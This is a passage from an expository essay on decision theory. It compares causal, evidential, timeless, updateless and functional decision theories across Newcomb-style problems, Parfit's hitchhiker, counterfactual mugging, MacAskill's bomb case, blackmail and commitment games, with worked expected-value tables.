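### Putting the theories in competition

Greene traces this disagreement about money to two ways of building a theory of rationality. Most philosophers start from principles that seem obvious, such as that one should choose what is best from one's present position, and accept whatever follows. Greene starts instead from results, because he thinks a rational way of deciding is one that reliably produces what the agent values, given what she believes. This leads him to "inceptive maximization", the view that she should follow the plan that would have maximized expected value at the beginning.

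Greene also predicts that reliable principles should spread, given enough time and a sufficiently varied environment, because people who follow unreliable ones will tend to have bad experiences as a result.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tests the theories by a similar standard. FDT competes directly against other decision theories in a simulated evolutionary environment, for which he has published the code. He also reports that FDT performs well on classical problems in game theory and argues that it could be extended to human problems. Topper treats the choice between theories as a practical matter, and holds that if one theory maximizes expected utility more effectively than the others, people should use it until a better one appears.

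A competition like this can show which rule earns most in the games the programmer includes. It will not persuade a two-boxer, who already admits that one-boxers earn more in Newcomb's problem. The outcome can also depend heavily on what the agents know about one another, as a simple calculation illustrates (it does not model Topper's program).

Suppose agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. A fraction *f* of the population follows FDT in the same way, and the rest are causal agents, who always defect. Agents who score well leave more descendants, who follow the same theory as their parents.

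| | Average for FDT agents | Average for causal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can recognise an opponent's theory | 1 + *f* | 1 |
| Agents cannot, and FDT agents cooperate | 2*f* | 1 + 2*f* |
| Agents cannot, and FDT agents defect | 1 | 1 |

FDT agents who can recognise one another cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, so they do better than causal agents and their share of the population grows. If they can't recognise one another, an FDT agent knows only that a fraction *f* of her possible opponents will choose as she does. Her expected score is 2*f* if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates whenever *f* is above one half. But causal agents then score exactly 1 more on average by defecting against the cooperators, so they multiply until FDT agents are no longer a majority and everyone defects.

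The FDT agents are poorer than the causal decision theorists around them while they cooperate, but each would be even poorer if their shared reasoning had recommended defecting. A two-boxer will recognise this situation, because she also thinks she made the best choice available to her even though other people ended up with more money.

### Commitment as a separate subject

Some recent work avoids the dispute over the word "rational" by treating commitment as a separate topic. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers an agent who made no commitment, realizes that she would have liked to make one, and acts accordingly. The paper calls this "updatelessness", because she evaluates her options without first taking her latest observation into account. Updatelessness does not determine how she works out the consequences of an option, so it can be combined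 with different views about causes and evidence. In these terms, FDT combines updatelessness with an alternative notion of causality, while the 2010 version of TDT has only the alternative notion.

In the essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied asks readers to commit now to doing, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment" and thinks that making it is good almost by definition. Someone who keeps it will act in practice as FDT recommends, but she need not believe that she controls the past, or that each of these acts is rational when considered alone. Under his proposal, decision theory could go on studying which choices are rational, while commitment theory studied how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally.

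This framing would let a causal theorist accept most of the practical advice without giving up her theory. She already agrees with Parfit that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and Schmied offers a general policy for doing so. It isn't the framing he prefers, though, and he thinks the original approach is closer to the truth.

The timing of the great commitment also matters, because by causal standards it is worth making only for predictions it can still influence, as with the agent who rewrote herself at 7 a.m. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has studied people's earlier selves closely enough to tell whether they would later follow FDT or merely make the great commitment. But suppose someone has made no such commitment and first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of her. Under FDT, she should take one box.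 A causal theorist who has adopted Schmied's proposal can tell her only that she should have committed sooner and may as well take both.

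## What should the agent do when it already knows what happened?

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing whether the opaque box is full. If she could look inside first, she would know what the predictor did, so leaving $1,000 behind would no longer give her reason to hope for a million. Supporters of FDT and UDT think she should sometimes leave the $1,000 anyway.

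### A ride out of the desert

The best-known case of this kind comes from Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

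Suppose the agent cares only about money and survival, so she has no moral reason to keep her word. The driver rescues her only if the driver judges that she will pay.

| What the agent would do in the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Dies, loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse | Dies, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing |

The expected value of each policy is:

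Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is the better policy by $979,010, and it stays better as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time. But once the agent has reached the city, she is safe whatever she does next, so paying gains her nothing and costs her $1,000.

A causal theorist refuses to pay because paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. An evidential theorist also refuses, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

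### Two open boxes

Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. As Yudkowsky and Soares present it, the agent can see into both boxes. One contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the other if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise she left it empty. She is right 99% of the time, and the agent now sees two full boxes.

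Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs gives the payoffs in this problem, assuming that an agent who sees an empty box takes the $1,000 from the other one.

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, and pays | −$1,000 | Sees the million, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rescued, and refuses | $0 | Sees the million, takes both | $1,001,000 |
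| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees an empty box, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who would leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent who would take both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes when they see that both are full, because this gives them $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

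An FDT agent takes only the million. She compares $990,010 with $11,000 even while looking at the full box, because she is choosing the output of her decision function for the input "both boxes full". The predictor worked out that output before deciding whether to fill the box. When she supposes that the output is "take both", she also supposes she would very probably have found the box empty.

When the agent sees that the box is full, she believes it, but she also thinks it would probably have been empty if she had reached a different conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish her beliefs from the situations she imagines to compare her options. They liken these imagined situations to notes on scratch paper.

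The same distinction explains Schwarz's example, in which FDT implies that a man should have children because his father faced the same choice. The man is certain that he exists, just as the hitchhiker is certain that she is in the city. Under FDT, neither concludes from this certainty that the past would have been the same if they had decided differently.

Many philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the way people tell the two stories influences these judgements. One story draws attention to a death in the desert, and the other to money left in a box. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. Someone who would pay out of gratitude or honesty can consistently take both boxes, since the predictor has done her no comparable favour. But a person who cares only about money and survival needs another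 reason to treat the two cases differently.

### How TDT handles the rescue

Yudkowsky counted the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, even though the 2010 version updates on what the agent observes, and she might therefore be expected to refuse to pay once she is in the city. He reasoned that after the rescue, she can still work out that the driver would have left her behind if her computation had produced "refuse".

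Whether he is right depends on how she combines her observation with surgery on the diagram. She might first learn what she can from the rescue, then change the output of her computation and recalculate everything that depends on it. The rescue depends on the driver's judgement, which depends on that output, so the rescue can change too. When she recalculates with refusal as the output, she dies in the desert, so she pays.

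Alternatively, she might change the output and then ignore every possibility in which she is not in the city. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. Yudkowsky's published formula fits the first method better, because it depends on what *would* follow from each output.

Even the first method can go wrong when the driver is fallible. Suppose the agent treats her rescue as evidence about whether the driver judged her correctly at this particular meeting. If she is sure that she will refuse to pay, she will conclude that the driver misjudged her. She may then reason that the same kind of mistake would have left her in the desert if she had been going to pay. Refusing now looks better, so she refuses, as she expected. With the figures above, she pays only if she initially thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that she will. An FDT agent avoids this problem because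 she doesn't use the rescue as evidence about whether the driver made a mistake.

### A coin that has already landed

In the next case, known as counterfactual mugging, the event the agent observes does not depend on her reasoning. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the same forum as Yudkowsky and Dai, devised the case.

A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he will give her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails. He explains all this truthfully and asks her to pay.

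If the predictor is always right, an agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, while one who would refuse can expect nothing. After tails, however, the agent knows that she will not get the $10,000 and that paying will make her $100 poorer.

Yudkowsky discussed this case, with larger sums, before Dai published UDT. He thought the agent should pay, because an agent that expected to meet many such problems would modify itself to pay in all of them. But he admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer. By the time the predictor asks for the money, the agent already knows how the coin landed. Yudkowsky wanted it to choose as it would have chosen without that knowledge, but he had no formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on what would have looked best in another.

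A diagram of the problem shows why his solution to the hitchhiker's problem does not help here. The hitchhiker's rescue depends on the agent's output, so changing the output can undo it. In this problem, once the agent has updated on tails, the coin stays tails whichever output she considers, because the toss does not depend on anything she computes. The prediction still varies with her output, but after tails no money depends on the prediction. She therefore compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay.

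A timeless agent might still have a special reason to pay. For example, if she expected the predictor to return tomorrow and toss again, her reasoning today might also determine whether she wins tomorrow. But TDT gives her no reason to pay when she knows that this is the only toss.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models the game as a short program that gives the agent $100 to start with and can run with the coin landing either way. If she would pay, she ends up with $0 in the run where the predictor asks for money and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If she would refuse, she ends up with $100 in both. Under UDT, the agent keeps both runs in her calculation even after she hears how the coin landed, so she pays.

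The predictor can be imperfect, because Dai requires only that the agent's decision to pay make a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With these sums, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough, since a 1% chance of $10,000 is worth $100.

Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on possibly solving a problem that Yudkowsky had left open. He thought they might have to accept the updateless approach unless someone found a simpler rule that gave the same result, but some of its consequences startled him. He imagined a coin toss after which one person wakes in a red room if the coin lands tails, while if it lands heads, one copy wakes in a red room and an enormous number wake in green rooms. If you wake in a red room and think you were equally likely to be any of the copies, the colour of your room is overwhelming evidence for tails. As Yudkowsky read UDT, you would still act as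 though heads and tails were equally likely.

FDT also recommends paying in the counterfactual mugging. The agent intervenes on the output of her decision function for the input "tails, and he asks for $100", without conditioning on tails. This assumes that the probabilities in the formula are the ones she had before the toss. If they already included the result, heads would have probability zero and she would refuse. So someone who uses FDT has to decide which earlier time the probabilities should come from, much as Meacham had to decide which beliefs count as a person's initial ones.

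| | Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Transparent boxes, both full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Refuse | Take both | Refuse |
| TDT, if changing the output can undo what she observed | Pay | Take the million only | Refuse |
| TDT, if she holds what she observed fixed | Refuse | Take both | Refuse |
| FDT | Pay | Take the million only | Pay |
| UDT | Pay | Take the million only | Pay |

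The disagreement is mostly about TDT. One reader on the forum argued that a timeless agent would also pay after tails, because her calculation should include what her decision procedure would have won after heads. Others thought TDT fails here because it updates on the result. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general argument for paying, which supports the second view.

Under UDT, the agent should pay after tails even when the coin is ordinary and nobody anywhere will receive the $10,000. People who pay can find some comfort in one interpretation of quantum physics: if the toss is a quantum event and both results occur in separate branches of the universe, another version of the agent does receive the prize.

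### Why choose a whole policy?

Drescher's version of the transparent boxes is stricter than the one Yudkowsky and Soares use. The predictor fills the box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind whether the box is full or empty. She is again wrong 1% of the time. The agent has four policies to choose from.

| If the box looks full | If the box looks empty | Expected value |
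|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 in both cases. An agent who follows it will occasionally see an empty box because the predictor has made a mistake. She must then leave the $1,000 and go home with nothing.

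An agent who considers one observation at a time might never find this policy. Suppose she expects to take the $1,000 whatever she sees. Changing only what she does when the box looks full lowers her expected payoff from $11,000 to $10,990. Changing only what she does when the box looks empty lowers her expected payoff to $10,010. Neither change is worth making alone, although making both would raise her expected payoff to $990,000.

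The agent can avoid this problem by comparing complete policies, as in Dai's revised version of UDT and the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. Her best choice after one observation can therefore depend on what she would do after a different observation that she will never make.

### Can knowing more make an agent worse off?

Economists usually assume that a rational person cannot expect to lose by learning something for free. If the information turns out to be useless, she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. In symbols, if *s* is what she might learn and *a* is an act, then

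Σ P(*s*) × maxₐ E(V | *a*, *s*) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(*s*) × E(V | *a*, *s*)

The left side is the average result when she can choose a different act for each thing she might learn. The right side is the best she can do if she must choose the same act whatever she learns. The reasoning assumes that nobody has already responded to how she would use the information, but a predictor has.

In the easier version of the transparent boxes, an evidential theorist who can see the million will take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so she can expect $11,000. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor knows it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem. She then takes only the box that might hold the million, and can expect $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent would pay for the blindfold. With these figures, she should pay up to $979,000.

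An FDT agent would turn down the blindfold even if it were free. She can expect $990,010 with her eyes open and $990,000 with the blindfold on. The extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor mistakenly leaves the box empty, because an agent who sees the mistake can still take the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists never assign negative expected value to information, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. An agent who chooses among policies can ignore new information and act as she would have acted without it. As long as other people respond only to how she acts, this policy gives her the same result as not knowing, so her best policy must be at least as good.

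That condition matters if, say, a gang would kill anyone who has seen its members' faces. A witness can't protect herself by acting as though she saw nothing, because the gang cares about what she knows, not only what she does. So even an FDT agent should look away. This problem would probably fail Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness, and their claim is safest for problems that pass it.

A timeless agent who updates has no such protection even in a fair problem. In the counterfactual mugging, she would agree to pay if she decided before hearing how the coin landed, and could expect to gain $4,950. If she hears the result first, she refuses and can expect nothing. She should therefore be willing to spend up to $4,950 to avoid hearing the result before she decides.

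### News from the future

Philosophers have also asked whether unusual information, such as from a time traveller or a supernatural source that reveals what will happen, could change what a causal theorist should do. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) examine two arguments of this kind, one by Nikk Effingham and one by Huw Price.

Effingham discusses a story by Daniel Nolan in which you travel back in time to an archaeological dig where everyone may keep what they find. You want a certain statue more than you want to keep both thumbs. A copy of tomorrow's newspaper, which is probably accurate, reports that a person with one thumb will find the statue. Everyone at the dig seems to have both thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks that you should cut off a thumb, and that a causal theorist should agree.

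Effingham's argument begins with a bet on a healthy, determined man who plans to travel to 1930 and kill his grandfather before the man's parent is conceived. A bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one that he will succeed. You would be foolish to bet on him at any odds, because you know that his grandfather survived. The man's gun will jam, or he will trip, or something else will stop him. Effingham concludes that when we ask what would happen in such cases, we should treat any possible accident, however unlikely, as closer to reality than an impossible success.

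This rule lets outcomes depend on choices in surprising ways. Suppose you can trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine, that he can't succeed, and that only an extremely unlikely virus could stop him. Then the virus would strike if you tricked him. Effingham says the virus therefore depends on your choice in the sense that matters to a causal theorist, although no physical process connects the two.

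Like Effingham, Yudkowsky objects to imagining combinations of events that the agent can already see are impossible. But Effingham's argument relies on the fact that the past can't be changed, and Yudkowsky's on the fact that one computation can't have two outputs. The published versions of TDT and FDT also give no method for handling the newspaper case. Their diagrams don't allow loops, and here the report leads you to cut off your thumb, which may in turn lead to the report.

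Price draws a broader conclusion than Effingham. He thinks foreknowledge reveals a fault in causal decision theory itself, and he proposes a different account of rational choice. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reject both arguments. They hold that a causal theorist can coherently keep making the equivalent of the two-box choice even when she has information from the future, but they do not claim that causal decision theory is correct.

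Bourne and Caddick Bourne use an example to explain why her choice can still look wrong. Someone who is not superstitious ignores a friend's warning and walks under a ladder. She immediately trips, drops her keys down a drain and sees a car crush her hat. Her decision was perfectly sensible, but she looks ridiculous. They think everyone who faces a Newcomb problem is in this position. Two-boxers look as if they have thrown away a million dollars, and one-boxers look as if they have refused a free thousand. Being absurd in this way is embarrassing but not irrational.

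If they are right, neither the hitchhiker who dies because nobody could trust her nor the person who leaves $1,000 in an open box has shown that her own theory is mistaken. To show that either theory is mistaken, a critic needs a principle that both sides have reason to accept, and MacAskill thinks he has found one.

### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes two open boxes, Left and Right. You must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

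A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

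Causal and evidential theorists pay $100 and take Right. MacAskill says that under FDT you should take Left, even though you know you will burn to death. If your algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would have too, so the predictor would not have planted the bomb and you would have saved $100.

MacAskill thinks this breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which any plausible decision theory should respect. Under this principle, a person who is certain of her situation and of what each act would give her should choose the act that gives her the most. He argues that nobody needs a theory of probability or prediction to see what to do in such a situation. If someone objects that we can never be completely certain of anything, he replies that a similar principle would cover cases of near-certainty.

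He does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the predictor never modelled how you would respond to a bomb, so your response has no effect on the prediction and even an FDT agent should take Right. Schmied removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. In that version, FDT does recommend taking Left.

The policies then compare as follows.

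| Response to seeing a bomb | Almost always | Once in a trillion trillion cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take Right | You see a bomb and pay $100 | You see no bomb |
| Take Left | You see no bomb and pay nothing | You see a bomb and die |

If dying is again as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $1,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴, or a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. A policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Right is the better policy only if you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

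Defenders of FDT therefore reply that MacAskill asks us to judge the policy by a case that its followers almost never meet. One reply compares the person who sees the bomb with a gambler who made a good bet, at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and lost. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* appeals instead to the subjunctive dependence between forecast and choice. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* also tries to refute MacAskill's charge that FDT makes bizarre recommendations.

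These replies show that someone choosing a policy before the predictor ran her simulation should choose Left. They also show that followers of FDT would very rarely be killed by the bomb. Out of a trillion trillion people with this policy, about one would die, and the rest would each save $100.

But MacAskill asks what that one person should do, and the rarity of her situation does not answer his question. She also differs from the gambler, who has already lost her stake, because she can see the bomb and can still save her life for $100. To explain why she shouldn't pay, a defender has to claim that the best policy determines the right act even for someone who can see that the policy has turned out badly for her, which is the Claim in dispute.

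MacAskill makes a related complaint that when Yudkowsky and Soares claim FDT gets the most utility, they do not make clear whether they are assessing acts, people or ways of making decisions. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly because she also needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. A method of deciding, like Parfit's useful dispositions, can be worth having even if it sometimes leads to bad acts, so the calculation above supports Left only as a policy.

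Some of the resistance to taking Left may also come from doubts that the thought experiment rules out. In real life, a person who saw a bomb would wonder whether the predictor was as accurate as people claimed, or whether the setup was a trap. Suppose she had thought beforehand that there was a 1 in 5,000 chance that someone would plant a bomb whatever she chose. A policy of taking Left would then have an expected cost of about $200, so even under FDT she should pay the $100 and take Right. Left is the better policy only because MacAskill stipulates a predictor far more reliable than anyone could reasonably believe in. This may explain why his example seems so compelling, but it doesn't remove the objection, since he can stipulate what he likes.

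The bomb also differs from the desert in a way the calculation doesn't show. The hitchhiker who pays in the city is probably alive only because she is the kind of person who pays. The person who burns was only harmed by being someone who takes Left, since otherwise she would have paid $100 and lived. Her position is more like that of the person who pays after the coin lands tails. Both give something up for a benefit they would have received if chance had gone differently, and both know that it did not.

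Someone might reasonably feel that it is right to pay the driver but wrong to take Left, the box with the bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs can't be used to defend that combination, because the hitchhiker in the city is also certain of her situation and knows that refusing to pay will leave her $1,000 better off. If the principle rules out taking Left, it also rules out paying the driver.

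## Can an opponent gain by committing first?

The driver in the desert decides whether to help the agent by forecasting her choice. An opponent could use the same kind of forecast to decide whether to threaten her. He might also bind himself to carry out the threat, so that his commitment is already in the past when she hears of it. Whether she should give in depends partly on whether he would have made that commitment if she were going to refuse.

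### Leaving the other side the last choice

The economist Schelling, whose robbery story Parfit borrowed, also gave the classic account of using commitment against an opponent. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), he imagines a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller knows that he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell at all, she has to accept.

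The tactic works only if the seller can see the bet and nobody can cancel it. Schelling points out that the third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller might offer him a small sum to release the buyer.

Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, only the other driver can prevent the collision, and if she realizes this, she has to give way. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

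Threats need commitment even more than bargaining does. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides wants only the concession. He doesn't want to perform the act, either before the victim responds or afterwards, so he has to bind himself to it.

Schelling argues that the victim's best defence is to act or commit before the threat is made. He mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, so a robber knows that threatening the driver is useless. Once the threatener has committed himself, though, it is too late for the victim to show stubbornness.

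This advice treats the opponent's commitment as fixed when the other side chooses. But the buyer made his bet because he expected the seller to give in. Schelling allows for a seller so angry that she keeps the house out of spite. If the buyer had foreseen that, he would not have made the bet, because it would have kept him from getting a house he wanted.

### A threat made because the victim would pay

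Suppose a threatener demands 50 from a woman and will otherwise do her 100 worth of harm. He has bound himself, so he will certainly do the harm if she refuses and certainly won't if she pays. Before threatening her, he correctly forecasts how she would respond. He makes the threat with probability *p* if he predicts that she will pay, and with probability *r* if he predicts that she will refuse. Her two policies have these expected values:

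Pay: *p* × (−50) = −50*p*

Refuse: *r* × (−100) = −100*r*

Refusing is better when 100*r* is less than 50*p*, or when *r* is below *p*/2.

| *p* | *r* | Pay | Refuse | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −40 | −10 | Refuse |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −40 | −40 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −40 | −60 | Pay |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −40 | −80 | Pay |

A causal theorist who has received the threat ignores *p* and *r*. She compares losing 50 with losing 100, so she pays. An FDT agent compares the policies even after the threat arrives, as she does with the transparent boxes. A timeless agent, as described in 2010, does the same if she allows a change in her output to undo what she has observed.

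The threshold of one half comes from the ratio of the demand to the harm. If the threatener demanded only 1 and still threatened a harm of 100, refusing would be better only when *r* was below *p*/100. A policy of refusing is therefore hardest to justify when the demand is small and the harm is enormous, because even a few threats made in error lead to a larger loss than regular payments.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example with this lopsided structure, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish damaging information, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay when they receive the blackmail letter, although both would have bought a binding commitment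 to refuse if offered one earlier. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who foresees this does not start the program.

The blackmailer may sometimes make a mistake. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and she would pay. (The paper gives the second rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

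An agent who refuses at the lower rate will occasionally receive a letter sent in error and lose $1,000,000 that she could have saved by paying $1,000. MacAskill's objection about the bomb applies to her too. Schwarz lists blackmail among the cases where, on the standard view, a person would be better off being irrational.

### Bad news that looks like a threat

Whether an agent is sent a letter can depend on how she would respond to it, even when the harm it mentions does not. In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether this is true. He then sends her a letter explaining that he writes only if either there are no termites and she will respond by paying him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay.

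An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that her house is sound. But if *t* is the probability of termites before any letter comes, the two policies cost:

Pay: $1,000,000*t* + $1,000(1 − *t*)

Refuse: $1,000,000*t*

Her policy determines when she gets a letter, but not whether the house has termites. A policy of paying just costs her an extra $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

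Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The causal agent supposes that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites. The functional agent supposes that if she had paid, the predictor would not have written to her, but she would have had termites anyway.

### An opponent who would commit anyway

If the threatener acts the same way whatever he predicts, *r* equals *p* and the victim should pay, because refusing doesn't deter him. With both at 0.8, she loses 80 on average by refusing and 40 by paying.

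A threatener might try to win by turning himself into someone who threatens everybody, since even a timeless victim gives in to such people. But if he did this because he foresaw that she would yield, his transformation depended on her policy, just as an ordinary threat would have. She can then apply the same inequality one step earlier, with *p* and *r* now standing for the probability that he transforms himself.

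*The Blackmail Equation*, an account of ideas Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, gives an early model of this contest. A Baron threatens to reveal his affair with a Countess unless she pays him 10. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100. The Baron can choose a tactic that depends on what she does, and he evaluates each tactic by assuming she will know it and choose her best reply.

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
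|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses the last tactic, and the other player pays because her decision procedure treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and the two players can't both hold it over each other. Newcomb's predictor holds the same position over the person choosing between the boxes.

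A Countess with a different procedure would not lose this way. The Baron gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if she doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if he is more than about 91% sure she will pay. If he works out that she would refuse, he doesn't make the threat.

One commenter proposed that the Countess give in only to a blackmailer who would have threatened her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made him that way. This fits the reasoning above, but she may not be able to tell why he is stubborn. Suppose a fraction *b* of her possible opponents are stubborn by nature, while the rest would make themselves stubborn only if they foresaw that she would yield. With the earlier demand of 50 and harm of 100, a policy of yielding to stubborn opponents costs her 50, because all of them become stubborn. Refusing costs her 100*b* on average, because only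 those who are stubborn by nature still threaten her. She should therefore refuse if *b* is below one half.

Even a naturally violent temper might run in a man's family because people gave in to his ancestors. Her choice now would not have changed what those people did unless they reasoned as she does, so she can mostly treat his temper as fixed, as she would a gene. She can't treat it that way if he trained himself to lose his temper after studying her.

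### Two drivers who won't swerve

In blackmail it is usually clear who is threatening whom, but the game of Chicken is harder because each side can regard the other as the aggressor. Two drivers head towards each other, and each may swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
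| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a game of chicken, if one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other does best to swerve. A driver might try to deter opponents from doing this by adopting a policy of never swerving for anyone who does. An opponent who can predict that she won't swerve, and who cares about the result, will then keep his wheel.

Now suppose both drivers decide, for the same defensive reason, to go straight whatever the other does. Each then faces an opponent who would commit anyway. Each would lose only 1 by swerving, but both have ruled it out, so they crash and lose 10 each.

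Exact copies who follow TDT would avoid this by both swerving, which gives them 0 each instead of −10. Drivers who reason differently can't count on matching each other.

A crash doesn't require either of them to be reckless. Suppose each must decide whether to throw away the wheel before seeing what the other has done. A driver who keeps her wheel will swerve in any case. If she thinks the other driver will commit with probability *s*, her expected payoffs are:

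Commit: (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (−10) = 1 − 11*s*

Wait: (1 − *s*) × 0 + *s* × (−1) = −*s*

Committing is better when *s* is below 0.1. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both throw away their steering wheels and crash.

Schelling described the same danger in an imaginary culture where anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound by their words. Face to face, whoever makes the first such offer wins. But if people bargain by letter, an offer binds its sender when it is signed, and the other party may already have signed an incompatible one. Schelling adds that fear of this can discourage people from committing.

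### Earlier in reasoning, not earlier by the clock

When the drivers can predict each other, it may not matter who throws out the steering wheel first. If a driver foresees at noon that her opponent will commit at one o'clock, and so decides to swerve, she has in effect moved second, though she decides first. One reader of *The Blackmail Equation* said that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that an agent's program already determines how it will respond to every situation, so there is no moment at which it first becomes committed.

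Demski's *Logical Time* (2018) offers a vocabulary for such cases. Logical time is the order in which pieces of reasoning depend on one another, regardless of when they happen. A chess player who considers moving her bishop might imagine the game that would follow, see that she would lose, and make a different move. The imagined game comes before her actual move in logical time, because the move depends on how the imagined game turned out. Similarly, if Newcomb's predictor works through the agent's reasoning, the forecast comes after that reasoning in logical time.

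Anyone who tries to predict an opponent is trying to be later in logical time. Demski points out that this isn't always an advantage. In Chicken, it can be better to be earlier, so that the other driver has to take your decision into account.

Demski presents the idea as an informal aid to thinking and doesn't want anyone to take it too seriously. One problem is that two agents who predict each other would each have to come after the other. Traditional game theory seems to allow such loops, since in a Nash equilibrium each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, as though both had moved second. Demski suggests that real prediction may avoid the loop, because a predictor who finishes before the agent has to use shortcuts and might be wrong, so the agent's own reasoning would always add a little information.

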